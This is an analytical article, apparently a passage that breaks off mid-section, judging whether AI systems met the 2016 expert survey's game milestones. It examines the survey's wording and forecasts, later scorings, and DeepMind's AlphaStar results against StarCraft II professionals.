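# Have AI systems met the expert survey's game milestones? Judging StarCraft, Angry Birds, Atari and learning from little play

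## What the survey asked about games

In the spring of 2016, AI Impacts, a research project that studies how artificial intelligence might develop, asked machine learning researchers to forecast the field's progress. The broadest question was when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers also estimated when AI would be able to do each of 32 much smaller tasks, or milestones. Six of these call for a program that plays a video game or the board game Go. The list also includes a poker tournament and a task of explaining a program's moves to a layman. Anyone can check such forecasts later, and the shortest period the survey asked about, ten years, ended in mid-2026.

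Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). They wrote to the 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in 2015. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of them replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Most respondents worked in universities.

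Far fewer people answered about any single milestone. Each respondent saw a random four of the 32, so each milestone would have had about 44 answers if everyone had replied. The six game milestones got between 24 and 44. AI Impacts then split those people between two versions of the question. *Atari early* (Grace, 2020) reports 19 answers to one version of the "all Atari games" milestone and 20 to the other. StarCraft had 24 answers in all, the fewest of any milestone.

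### How a program learns a game

Four of the six items restrict what a program may know beforehand or how much it may play, and readers need a few terms to understand these restrictions.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error instead of being shown the right move. It acts more or less at random at first, receives a number as its reward (for points scored or a win, for example), and adjusts itself to make the actions that led to reward more likely. This usually takes a great deal of play. For games with an opponent, researchers often use self-play, in which the program trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so that an opponent of about its own strength is always available.

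An emulator is software that imitates an old games console closely enough for an ordinary computer to run the original games. Most Atari research uses the Arcade Learning Environment, which Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) called an essential benchmark for reinforcement learning. Its full test set has 57 games. Emulators can run faster than the original console, and researchers can run many copies at once, so they measure a program's experience in game time rather than real time.

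The Atari console drew 60 images, or frames, a second. A program normally chooses an action and holds it for four frames before choosing again. Each choice is one decision step, so there are 15 steps a second. One of the survey's items allows twenty minutes of play, which is 72,000 frames or 18,000 decision steps.

### The six items

The quotations in this table agree with AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, a copy of the questionnaire taken from the survey software.

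| Item | Operative wording | Note attached to it |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | "Beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time", with "a video of the screen" as input | A real-time strategy game with continuous play, a huge range of possible actions, partly hidden enemies and long-term planning, such as preparing a surprise attack |
| Angry Birds | "Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players" | Players use a catapult to knock down two-dimensional block towers efficiently; the Angry Birds contest at IJCAI, an AI conference, has the same goal |
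| All Atari | "Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge" | Frostbite and similar games count too, although the player must plan towards sub-goals in them and deep Q-networks had struggled there |
| Half of Atari | "Outperform human novices on 50% of Atari games" after 20 minutes of training play, again with no game-specific knowledge | The original deep Q-network beat professional testers on 47% of games, but only after hundreds of hours of play |
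| Go | "Defeat the best Go players" after training on no more games than those players have played | AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself; Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life |
| Unfamiliar game | Play "a randomly selected computer game, including difficult ones", about as well as a novice, after "less than 10 minutes of game time" | The system may train on other games |

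The deep Q-network is a reinforcement learning program for Atari games that the laboratory DeepMind described in 2015. AlphaGo is DeepMind's Go program, and Lee Sedol is a Korean Go professional and one of the strongest players of his generation.

The human standard varies by item. For StarCraft, Angry Birds and Go, it is the best players alive. For all Atari games, it is a professional game tester, who need not be a champion, and for the remaining two items it is a novice. An item with a low human standard can still be hard. The notes on Go and on half of Atari show that programs already had much of the required skill in 2016. AlphaGo was a very strong player, and the deep Q-network beat professionals, not just novices, on nearly half the games. Respondents had to forecast how soon a program could reach that skill with only as much play as a human gets. According to the figures in the Go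 note, AlphaGo had played about 2,000 times as much as Lee Sedol.

Only the unfamiliar-game item has a sentence about practice on other games. The other five neither allow nor forbid it. This probably mattered little to respondents in 2016, but it matters for any program that has already trained for a long time on something else before it starts a game.

The StarCraft item is incomplete in the 2017 paper's table of milestone descriptions. Its sentence breaks off after "at least 50", leaving out the condition about video, and the list of the game's features follows directly. The questionnaire has the full sentence, so the condition was part of what respondents were forecasting.

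### Two versions of the question, and two sets of forecasts

AI Impacts asked some respondents how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities framing). It asked the rest how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years framing). In both framings, "feasible" meant roughly that a top laboratory could do the task within a year if it chose to.

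The next table gives the median answers AI Impacts published. The dates count forward from May and June 2016, when respondents answered. The last column gives the point by which Grace and colleagues put the chance of meeting the milestone at 50%, after combining the two groups.

| Item | Answers | Years to a 10 / 50 / 90% chance | The same as dates | Chance within 10 / 20 / 50 years | Even chance, groups combined |
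|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 24 | 2 / 5 / 10 | mid-2018 / mid-2021 / mid-2026 | 70 / 90 / 99% | 6 years |
| Angry Birds | 39 | 2 / 4 / 6 | mid-2018 / mid-2020 / mid-2022 | 90 / 95 / 99.5% | 3 years |
| All Atari | 38 | 5 / 10 / 15 | mid-2021 / mid-2026 / mid-2031 | 50 / 60 / 92.5% | 8.8 years |
| Half of Atari | 33 | 2 / 5 / 10 | mid-2018 / mid-2021 / mid-2026 | 40 / 75 / 95% | 6.6 years |
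| Go | 42 | 3.5 / 8.5 / 19.5 | late 2019 / late 2024 / late 2035 | 10 / 25 / 60% | 17.6 years |
| Unfamiliar game | 44 | 5 / 10 / 15 | mid-2021 / mid-2026 / mid-2031 | 25 / 50 / 80% | 12.4 years |

By October 2026, fifteen of the eighteen dates in the fourth column have passed. The three still ahead are the 90% dates for all Atari games and for the unfamiliar game, both in mid-2031, and for Go, in late 2035. Missing a 50% date is only weak evidence against a forecast, since an event with an even chance of happening by a given date will miss it half the time. Missing a 90% date is stronger evidence. Those dates have passed for StarCraft, half of the Atari games and Angry Birds, which is the strongest test of the three because its date passed four years ago.

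The two framings produced clearly different forecasts, although both should elicit the same opinion. For Go, people asked to name a year put the 50% chance at eight and a half years, while people asked to name a probability gave only 10% within ten years. For half of Atari games, the first group gave 90% within ten years and the second gave 40%. The groups agreed only on all Atari games, at 50% within ten years, and Grace pointed out that even those forecasts diverged later, with the first group giving 90% after 15 years and the second 60% after 20. Some disagreement is to be expected because the groups were small and made up of different people. But across the survey, the group asked for probabilities nearly always gave later forecasts, a pattern too regular to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues knew of no clear guidance on which framing predicts better, so they gave both equal weight.

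The experts' forecast for a game item therefore depends somewhat on which answers are used. The fixed-years group's ten-year chances add up to 2.85, so that group expected very roughly three of the six tasks to be feasible by mid-2026. The other group's dates imply at least 4.2. These totals are only a guide, because medians from different people do not strictly add. The even-chance dates also change when the combined figures are used. They then fall in late 2028 for the unfamiliar game and early 2034 for Go, so neither has arrived.

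The method of combining answers matters almost as much. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three numbers, then averaged the curves. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reanalyzed the 2016 answers using both this method and a second one, which takes the median of the numbers that define each curve's shape. From the same answers about all Atari games, averaging gives a 50% chance by 2025, while the median method gives a 50% chance by late 2033.

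The data are also sparse. AI Impacts gives a median chance of 70% that AI would meet the StarCraft milestone within ten years, whereas Zhang and colleagues' re-analysis gives 55%, based on twelve answers ranging from 5% to 100%. With answers so widely spread, adding or removing one or two could shift the median by 15 percentage points. The StarCraft forecast is best read only as "more likely than not".

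### The wording in later surveys

Researchers have repeated the survey four times, in late 2019, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. A verdict on the 2016 wording applies to a later survey only if that survey used the same wording, which the 2019 survey did not.

For that survey, Zhang and colleagues reused 18 of the old milestones. These included only two of the six game items, Angry Birds and all Atari games, and both were reworded. The 2016 Angry Birds item referred to new levels in general, while the new one required the program to outperform the best humans at the competition's "Man vs Machine Challenge". The new Atari item dropped the condition of "no game-specific knowledge" and instead required the program to learn every game from scratch, which Zhang and colleagues glossed as "without human demonstrations". This rules out recordings of human play. It is less clear whether the new wording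 also rules out other kinds of help, such as a programmer adjusting the settings separately for each game, as the older phrase arguably does.

The 2019 survey also replaced feasibility with a requirement that a milestone be "achieved and made public", so that outsiders could more easily tell when it had been met. If a laboratory could beat the best Angry Birds players within a year but never did, that would satisfy the 2016 item but not the 2019 one. The 2019 list added a game item on beating humans at speed runs (finishing a game as fast as possible) in open-world games such as Minecraft.

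The three later rounds are part of AI Impacts' own series. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the round in which 2,778 researchers made forecasts in October 2023. The paper's journal version, which Korzekwa co-wrote, gives 738 as the number of respondents in the previous round, in 2022. The 2023 round still included the Atari milestone, which TIME (2024) described as beating professional gamers at "all Atari games". That label is too short to show whether the clause on game-specific knowledge was kept.

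AI Impacts collected the latest survey responses in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports 1,580 respondents after exclusions, all drawn from authors who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It covers the arrival of human-level AI and the risk of catastrophe but doesn't mention any games.

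## Setting the rules before looking at any system

People who have judged these milestones disagree even about the same program. Zhang and colleagues counted the Atari milestone as met because DeepMind's program Agent57 had beaten the usual human benchmark in March 2020. Two people who scored all 32 milestones in 2023 counted the Atari milestone as unmet, although Agent57 had been public for three years. The judges most likely had different ideas of what the milestone required.

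It is safer to settle such questions before looking at any program. A judge who starts from a famous result can easily stretch or tighten the wording to fit it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the milestone's wording into clauses.
2. Write down a strict and a loose reading of each clause.
3. Decide whether the task has to be feasible or demonstrated.
4. Look for evidence, and check it against each clause separately.

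### Clauses and their readings

The requirements in the six game items fall into five groups.

| Clause | Where it matters | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | All six items | The people named, playing at full strength; "the best" means those at the very top at the time | A recognized stand-in, such as a leading professional or a published human score |
| Success rate | StarCraft gives a figure (50%); the others only ask the program to beat or match people | Enough games, on equal terms, to rule out luck | A better average score, or one match won |
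| Input | StarCraft | Video of the screen and nothing else during play | Any data limited to what a player could have seen |
| Training allowance | Half of Atari, Go and the unfamiliar game; both Atari items also ban game-specific knowledge | All earlier play counts unless the item exempts it, and settings adjusted for one game count as knowledge | Only play of the game in question counts, and ordinary adjustment is acceptable |
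| Scope of games | Both Atari items, the unfamiliar game, and the new levels in Angry Birds | Every game for the console, or a truly random draw | The standard test set, or a varied sample |

A single system has to satisfy every clause of the milestone. If one program beats top StarCraft players using data no human could see, and another plays from video but loses to amateurs, neither has met it. The two results may still suggest that a laboratory could build a program that plays from video and beats top players.

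Working from the clauses also guards against being misled by short labels. In his June 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander's table of milestones requires the program to beat "the best human Atari players", but the survey item only asks it to outperform professional game testers, which is a lower standard. Patrick Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, labels one item "Win any random computer game", but that item only requires playing about as well as a novice. These labels may not have affected either man's verdicts, but a reader who has only the label will look for the wrong evidence.

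The main argument for strict readings is that the questionnaire's text is the only thing every respondent to an item certainly saw. Two judges who disagree about AI can still agree on whether a program received only video. But a strict reading can require measurements nobody has made. A strict verdict on "all Atari games" needs a professional tester's score on every game for the console, while researchers normally test on 57. The milestone could then stay open for years because those human scores are missing, however well programs played.

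Respondents were forecasting whatever they pictured when they read a sentence or two, so a loose reading tries to work out what that was. Grace read the Atari item this way, guessing how respondents had usually understood "all Atari games". The method is reasonable, but what the best program has done since 2016 can influence a guess about what respondents had in mind then, so the loose reading needs to be fixed in advance too.

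A loose reading can be stricter than a literal one. The StarCraft item sets no limit on how fast the program may give commands, but a respondent may have assumed it would play at roughly human speed. Reading the item that way adds a condition that its text doesn't contain.

The choice between the two readings matters only when they give different verdicts, and then it is useful to report which clause causes the difference.

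### "Feasible" or "demonstrated"

The survey's test is whether a top lab could do the task within a year if it chose to. This hypothetical suits the respondents, because machine learning researchers know more about what their methods can do than about what a company will spend money on. It also means that a lack of interest in a game does not count as failure.

The drawback is that feasibility is hard to judge when no lab has tried the task. If a lab tries and succeeds, the task was feasible. If a well-funded lab works hard at it for a year and fails, that is good evidence that it wasn't, at least at the start of that year. Without an attempt, a judge can only look at how far the best existing program falls short and estimate how long closing the gap would take. Grace argued in this way that a well-resourced lab could probably cover all Atari 2600 games within a year, but another informed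 person could look at the same gap and expect it to take three.

The 2019 survey used the test "demonstrated", which avoids the guesswork because outsiders can read the paper, watch the matches and check the conditions. A demonstration also shows that a task is feasible, since a top laboratory can presumably repeat within a year what a laboratory has already done. The lack of a demonstration doesn't show that a task is infeasible.

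Public firsts can also mislead. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* points out that a program may be the first to do X by a fluke or because someone defined X sloppily. Its examples include Racter, a simple piece of special-purpose software credited with a book that people found interesting only because a computer had written it, and the early programs that "passed" the Turing test mostly because the judges were unqualified. A single exhibition match under unusual rules carries the same risk, so the demonstration should be checked against the milestone's clauses.

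It makes sense to keep the two verdicts separate because each test covers a weakness of the other. "Demonstrated" comes first because others can check it. For any clause that fails, the judge can then estimate, with reasons, whether a top lab could meet it within a year. Merging the verdicts would hide how much rests on observation rather than the judge's estimate.

### Levermore's substitute

Levermore looked for a version of "feasible" that he could check from public information. He asked whether AI labs had achieved a milestone, and disclosed it, within one year after the forecast date. He allowed the extra year because, under the definition, a lab that starts on a task the day it becomes feasible should finish within twelve months. He was writing roughly six and a half years after the survey, so he scored only the forecasts for the first five and a half years.

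He judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. He roughly estimated that the experts had expected about nine. He judged that none of the six game milestones had been met, and concluded that AI had progressed faster in text generation and coding than the experts predicted, and more slowly in game playing and robotics.

The conclusion about games rests on only three of the six false verdicts, those for StarCraft, Angry Birds and half of Atari. The experts gave these milestones an even chance of being met by dates within the scored period. They did not expect the other three so soon, so the lack of results on those doesn't show that progress was slow.

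Levermore also changed two verdicts on 3 March 2023, two days after publishing the tally. He changed StarCraft from true to false after accepting that "the best" players meant the very best, not professionals in general. He changed "Explain", the milestone about describing a program's play to a layman, from false to true, partly because ChatGPT had explained its moves well when he played Scrabble with it. The milestone's wording covers any computer game that a machine can play well, so a single game of Scrabble is weak evidence, and he said he was "just about convinced".

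The count stayed at 10, but the experts' Brier score rose from 0.19 to 0.21. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, so lower is better. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

The StarCraft change contributed nothing to that rise. For each milestone, Levermore took the experts' forecast to be the highest of their three probabilities (10%, 50% or 90%) whose date had arrived, or 10% if none had. For StarCraft that was 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. For "Explain" it was 10%, which scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. Spread over 32 milestones, the extra 0.80 raises the average by 0.025, from 0.1875 to 0.2125.

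No ruling on Angry Birds or half of Atari would have changed the score, because the forecasts for both also stood at 50%. The forecasts for all Atari games, Go and the unfamiliar game stood at 10%, so each would add 0.025 to the score if ruled true. Accepting Zhang and colleagues' verdict on Atari would raise the score to about 0.24. One more change of that kind would take it to 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything. Levermore's finding that the experts forecast fairly well therefore depends on one or two close verdicts.

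### Does the substitute make the experts look worse?

Levermore acknowledged that his rule was probably conservative, since labs may never attempt a feasible task or may keep their results private. He did not correct for either possibility.

One reader objected that this made the forecasts seem worse than they were, and cited Angry Birds as a task that looked achievable but that probably nobody was attempting. Levermore agreed that this was a weakness of both his analysis and the original survey. He guessed that if top labs had tried a year earlier, there was a 40–50% chance they would by then have achieved two of four milestones: Angry Birds, half of Atari, Go from few games, and folding laundry. He had spent less than fifteen minutes on the estimate and put little weight on it.

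The objection is sound in principle but doesn't apply to the score he published. The experts gave none of the 22 milestones he marked false more than a 50% chance, so changing any of them to true would have left the Brier score unchanged or made it worse. If the rule was too strict, it made the experts' score too good by treating some of their low forecasts as correct.

It would matter for a milestone the experts had been confident about, and Angry Birds was nearly one. Its 90% date was six years after the survey, just outside Levermore's cut-off of five and a half years. Alexander, who allowed no extra year, counted it as the only milestone whose outcome fell outside the experts' 90% range. If Levermore had dropped the extra year and kept all his verdicts, the score would have been 0.23.

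The extra year still affects what counts as late. The 90% dates for StarCraft and half of Atari fell in mid-2026, so under Levermore's rule a lab has until mid-2027 to publish a success. The same deadline applies to the even-chance dates for all Atari games and the unfamiliar game. The extended deadline for the 90% Angry Birds forecast passed in mid-2023.

### What "given" limits

The StarCraft item requires a program to win "given a video of the screen". This condition could apply only to what the program uses during a match, or also to what it learns from beforehand. A program that trained on detailed game records but played from video alone would pass on the first reading and fail on the second.

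The dispute began over a different milestone, writing Python code for algorithms such as quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list. In the item's hypothetical, the system is "given only" a specification of a sorted list and several examples of quicksort at work. Levermore marked it true, with language models such as OpenAI's Codex in mind, which had trained on public code that includes quicksort programs. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts held strongly that large language models did not count for the sorting milestones. A model trained on finished quicksort programs has received far more than a specification and some examples.

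Levermore replied that "given" describes what the system receives after training, when someone sets it the task. If the survey had meant to restrict training, he argued, it would have said "trained only on". He compared this to StarCraft, where a program may train on more than video as long as it uses only video while playing. He was unsure of the argument, and said he had not yet shown it to Stein-Perlman.

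His reading is better for StarCraft because the phrase applies to beating an opponent, which happens in a match. AI Impacts also mentioned training explicitly when it wanted to limit training, as in the Go item and the item on half of the Atari games.

The parallel supports his Python verdict less strongly. The Python item has the word "only", which the StarCraft item lacks, and its short list of materials suggests that the system was meant to work out the method from examples. If the system may have seen the finished program many times, the examples hardly matter. A judge can therefore let a StarCraft program learn from anything and still think that Codex did not meet the Python milestone.

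### Later scorings

Alexander graded the list again in June 2023 and marked all six game items as unmet in each of his three tables. He called the task "hard and subjective" and mentioned three judges without naming them. His first table shows eleven milestones as met, which are Levermore's ten plus the high-school history essay. The two later tables show nine, because they change speech transcription and building a new view of a scene from video back to unmet. His agreement with Levermore on the game items is weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be, since Levermore had thanked Alexander for comments on his post.

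Zhang and colleagues, whose earlier count runs only to 1 January 2022, found that AI had met two of the 2016 milestones by then, Atari and poker. The forecasts implied about four, with a range of one to seven. Zhang and colleagues added that other milestones might already be feasible. Alexander dates four milestones to 2021 or earlier, but only poker is on both lists.

Later forecasts can't replace a fresh scoring, because respondents may not know of a success or may not accept it. AI Impacts repeated its 2016 questions with the same wording in 2022, and the new respondents gave even-chance dates of 2024 for Angry Birds, 2025 for StarCraft, 2027 for both Atari items and 2032 for Go and the unfamiliar game. These dates don't establish that the milestones were still unmet in 2022, since the same group gave 2027 for winning at poker, which all three of Alexander's judges agreed a program had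 achieved in 2019.

Nobody seems to have published new verdicts on the game items between 2024 and October 2026. Levermore marked the history essay as met for January 2024 but gave no verdict for that date on any of the six games. The latest published verdicts on the games are more than three years old and predate the survey's ten-year mark.

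## Judging StarCraft: did AlphaStar beat the best players?

The StarCraft item requires a program to "Beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time". The main candidate is DeepMind's AlphaStar, which won ten games out of ten against two professionals in December 2018 and reached the top league of the game's European server in 2019. Neither result involved the best players. AlphaStar apparently played one of them, the Finnish champion Serral, but accounts of those games conflict.

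### The game and its ratings

StarCraft II is a war game from Blizzard Entertainment, and its tournaments are mostly one against one. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. Workers gather resources, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, research and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. A typical game lasts about ten minutes.

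Both players act at the same time, and each sees only what their own units can see, so they have to send scouts to find out what the other is building. No army is best against all others. Professionals usually specialize in one race, but they have to be able to play against all three.

Blizzard's online service, Battle.net, gives each player a matchmaking rating, or MMR, which rises with wins and falls with losses. It sorts players by rating into seven leagues, the highest of which, Grandmaster, holds the top 200 players in each region.

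### How AlphaStar learned

AlphaStar began by imitating people. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the 2019 version. Its neural network first trained on 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top 22%, learning to predict what the human would do next at each point. The researchers then trained it further on 16,000 winning games by very strong players. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players.

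Reinforcement learning came next, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A program that starts from random play has almost no chance of finding a good strategy this way, because it must give thousands of commands before it receives a reward. The researchers therefore penalized AlphaStar for straying far from human play, and sometimes rewarded it for copying the opening of a particular human game. In a smaller experiment, an agent trained without human data was weaker than the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent.

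Ordinary self-play works badly in StarCraft. An agent may learn to beat its current self and forget how to beat an older version, like someone who moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without improving. DeepMind's solution was a league, which keeps frozen copies of earlier agents as opponents. The league has three kinds of learner:

- Main agents try to beat everyone.
- Main exploiters look for strategies that beat the current main agents.
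- League exploiters look for strategies that beat every player in the league.

A main agent plays about half of its games against past players, and the ones it is least likely to beat are picked most often. If P is the agent's probability of beating an opponent, the chance of drawing that opponent is proportional to (1 − P)^p, which is zero for an opponent the agent always beats. A larger p shifts more of these games toward the hardest opponents.

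Exploiters keep attacking a weakness until the main agents learn to defend against it, so an exploiter doesn't have to be a good player in general. When a main exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, the league saves a copy of it and resets the original to its imitation-trained state to look for another weakness. In a small test, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' score on an internal scale of playing strength from 1,540 to 1,824.

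AlphaStar trained on a huge amount of play. The agents of December 2018 each played up to 200 years of StarCraft in 14 days of training. For the 2019 version, DeepMind trained twelve agents for 44 days and ran 16,000 games at once for each. Vinyals and colleagues give no total in years, but their figures for processing speed imply very roughly 1,100 to 2,200 years per agent. The StarCraft item sets no limit on training, so neither the amount of play nor the use of human recordings counts against AlphaStar.

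### Ten wins and a loss

AlphaStar's first professional opponent was Dario Wünsch, who plays as "TLO". It beat him 5–0 on 12 December 2018, according to the timeline in AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. TLO is a Zerg professional, but he played Protoss because the agents had learned to play only Protoss-versus-Protoss games. DeepMind rated his Protoss play at Grandmaster level, so he was a strong opponent, though not at his best.

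After another week of training, AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, who specializes in Protoss, 5–0 on 19 December. DeepMind kept both results secret until 24 January 2019.

The match against MaNa is the better evidence, but its value depends partly on how good he was. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post announcing the results, called him one of the world's strongest players and one of the ten strongest Protoss players. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, found that he seemed to have finished 13th in the 2018 World Championship Series Circuit. The circuit was for players outside South Korea, and South Koreans took half of the sixteen places at that year's world finals. MaNa was a strong professional but not a contender for the title. Korzekwa also noted that beating him does not imply that AlphaStar was the better player overall.

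The format also helped the program. All ten games used the same map, Catalyst, and DeepMind entered a different agent in each game, drawn from the best of the league. Professionals normally change their plan after losing the first game of a series, but what MaNa learned about one agent may not have applied to the next.

MaNa got another chance in a live exhibition game in January 2019, and this time he won. He faced a new prototype that had trained for only seven days and had to move a camera around the map as a human does. The earlier agents had seen all visible units at once. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on the StarCraft site TL.net, credits MaNa's win to careful scouting and a powerful army of Immortals. The agent had massed Stalkers and failed to adapt to the Immortals, a standard counter to that unit.

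One loss is weak evidence of an unfinished prototype's average strength. DeepMind rated the prototype above 7,000, but on an internal leaderboard of agents, so the rating can't be compared directly with a human's.

### What changed between January and October 2019

DeepMind described the December matches as free of "any game restrictions". That was true of the game's rules, but the agents could play only one race, against one race, on one map. By October DeepMind had removed or loosened all three limits and made the agents' view and speed more like a human's.

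| Condition | Matches of December 2018 | Ladder trial of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar's race | Protoss | All three, with a separate agent for each |
| Opponent's race | Protoss | Any |
| Maps | One | Four of the seven in use |
| Opponents | Two professionals, five games each | Whoever Battle.net matched it with, among players who had opted in |
| Opponent's knowledge | Knew it was a program | Faced an anonymous account |
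| View and speed | All visible units at once; looser speed limit | Movable camera; tighter speed limit |

The limit on which race AlphaStar could play matters least for the milestone. Human champions also specialize, and a Zerg champion doesn't have to play Terran well to be considered a champion.

The limit on the opponent's race matters much more. "The best human players" include Zerg and Terran champions, and an agent that can only play against Protoss can't face them playing their own race. The reigning world champion in December 2018, Serral, was a Zerg player. Even if AlphaStar had won every game of Protoss against Protoss, it would not have been tested against most of the best players.

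The single map falls somewhere in between. Professionals have to prepare for a pool of maps, while an agent trained on one map can tailor its openings to the terrain. The ladder trial mostly removed this advantage by using four maps. Blizzard had changed the pool a few weeks earlier, and DeepMind kept to the four maps that were in both pools rather than retrain. Human players may also narrow their choice to four.

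Because DeepMind changed everything between the two events, nobody can work out from the results how much each limit had helped.

### The trial on the European ladder

The ladder is Battle.net's system of ranked games. In July 2019 Blizzard invited European players to opt in to games against AlphaStar, but they were not told which games those were. DeepMind tested three versions of each race's agent. For each race, the imitation-only version played 30 games, the version with 27 days of league training played 60, and the final version, with 44 days, played 30.

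The secrecy failed for a while. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* describes how players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and saw commands in the replays that a human would find extremely hard or impossible to give. This happened after about 50 games, and DeepMind ended the middle test early, while the ratings were still rising. DeepMind spread the final games over several accounts to make the program harder to spot.

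The final Protoss agent earned a rating of 6,275, the Terran agent 6,048 and the Zerg agent 5,835, all at Grandmaster level. Together the agents won 61 of 90 games, and Vinyals and colleagues placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked European players.

Whether AlphaStar's 68% win rate meets the milestone depends on who its opponents were. Battle.net matches players of similar strength, and by Blizzard's formula a 68% win rate implies that these opponents were on average about 260 points weaker than the agents. Being better than 99.8% of 90,000 people still leaves 180 who could be stronger, enough to include every leading professional in Europe. Most of the leading South Koreans do not play on the European server.

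AlphaStar played professionals on the ladder, winning some games and losing others, according to Alex Irpan's *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* (2019). Irpan, a machine learning researcher, had predicted in July that it would "beat everyone in blind games", and he called that forecast "rather decidedly wrong". He described a rough consensus that AlphaStar had clear gaps in its knowledge of the game and made up for them with very good execution.

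### Estimating its chances against a top player

Blizzard's rating model turns the difference between two ratings into a probability of winning. In the simplified form that Vinyals and colleagues used, it is

P(AlphaStar wins) = Φ((r − s) / 568)

where r is AlphaStar's rating, s is the opponent's, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. Equal ratings give Φ(0), which is 50%. AlphaStar therefore meets the 50% clause only against players rated no higher than itself.

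Vinyals and colleagues give a rating for only one named player, TLO. They calculated 6,334 from his latest 200 games to check that their method agreed with Battle.net's figure of 6,336. They give no rating for a world champion, so the last two columns of this table use illustrative round numbers.

| Agent | Rating | Against TLO (6,334) | Against a player rated 6,500 | Against a player rated 7,000 |
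|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 46% | 35% | 10% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 31% | 21% | 5% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 19% | 12% | 2% |

None of the agents reaches 50% even against TLO, who ranked below MaNa and well below the champions.

Each rating is uncertain because it is based on only 30 games. By the same formula, 30 games against equal opponents give a standard error of about 130 points. The Protoss agent may well have been as good as TLO or better. It could have been as good as a player rated 6,500, since its rating would have to be off by less than two standard errors. It is very unlikely to have been as good as a player rated 7,000.

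The formula seems to fit. Vinyals and colleagues found that AlphaStar's ladder results followed it closely, as did those of human players rated above 6,000. But they cautioned that anonymous games don't measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly, as a champion could in a long series. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher who spoke to Scientific American, thought AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen and "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". In *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's post on the ladder results, MaNa said he could still spot weaknesses too. If Churchill and MaNa were right, the percentages in the table are too high for a series in which the human knows the opponent.

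### The games against Serral

Joona Sotala, who plays Zerg as "Serral", won the world championship in 2018 and is one of the strongest players in the game's history, so he counts as one of "the best" on any reading. If AlphaStar beat him at least half the time on fair terms, it would have a good claim to meeting this clause.

The games took place at BlizzCon, Blizzard's fan convention, in Anaheim on 1 and 2 November 2019. *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google's DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* (Mamiit, 2019) reported that visitors could try to beat AlphaStar on computers that Blizzard had set up. Serral was there for the world finals and lost in the semifinals.

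The score is not well established. In a TL.net forum thread with posts by franzji (2019) and others, one poster linked to two tweets by TLO and gave the result as 4–1 to AlphaStar, with both sides playing Zerg. Another replied that Serral couldn't use his own equipment or set up his hotkeys, the keyboard shortcuts professionals use to control their armies. Someone else thought the games involved Protoss. When Levermore scored the milestones in 2023, he wrote that AlphaStar had beaten Serral "2/3 times" with heavy restrictions on Serral. Both reported scores have AlphaStar winning more games than it lost, but the accounts differ on which races were played.

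The BlizzCon games are also missing from the Nature paper. *AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a master's thesis by one of that paper's joint first authors, describes them as an additional evaluation done after the published research. The games were not part of the paper's peer review and did not follow the blind design of the ladder trial.

Even an undisputed 4–1 would leave considerable doubt. A program with an even chance in each game would win at least four out of five about 19% of the time, and one with a 30% chance would do so about 3% of the time. Two wins out of three would be weaker evidence, since a program with a 30% chance would win at least two about 22% of the time. A 4–1 score would be some evidence that AlphaStar was competitive with Serral as he played that day.

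The handicap is the larger problem. Professionals give several commands a second from muscle memory, and they lose much of that ability on an unfamiliar keyboard without their own shortcuts. A 4–1 win by the Zerg agent would also be very surprising because its ladder rating was about 500 points below TLO's. Either the conditions hurt Serral badly, the agent was much stronger than its ladder results suggested, or both. These games can't show that AlphaStar would win half the time against Serral on his own equipment.

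A poster in the forum thread *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races* (2019) recalled that Serral had beaten AlphaStar in a separate game between Terran and Zerg, but this claim is also unverified.

### Who counts as "the best"?

The verdict on this clause depends on how many people "the best human Starcraft 2 players" covers.

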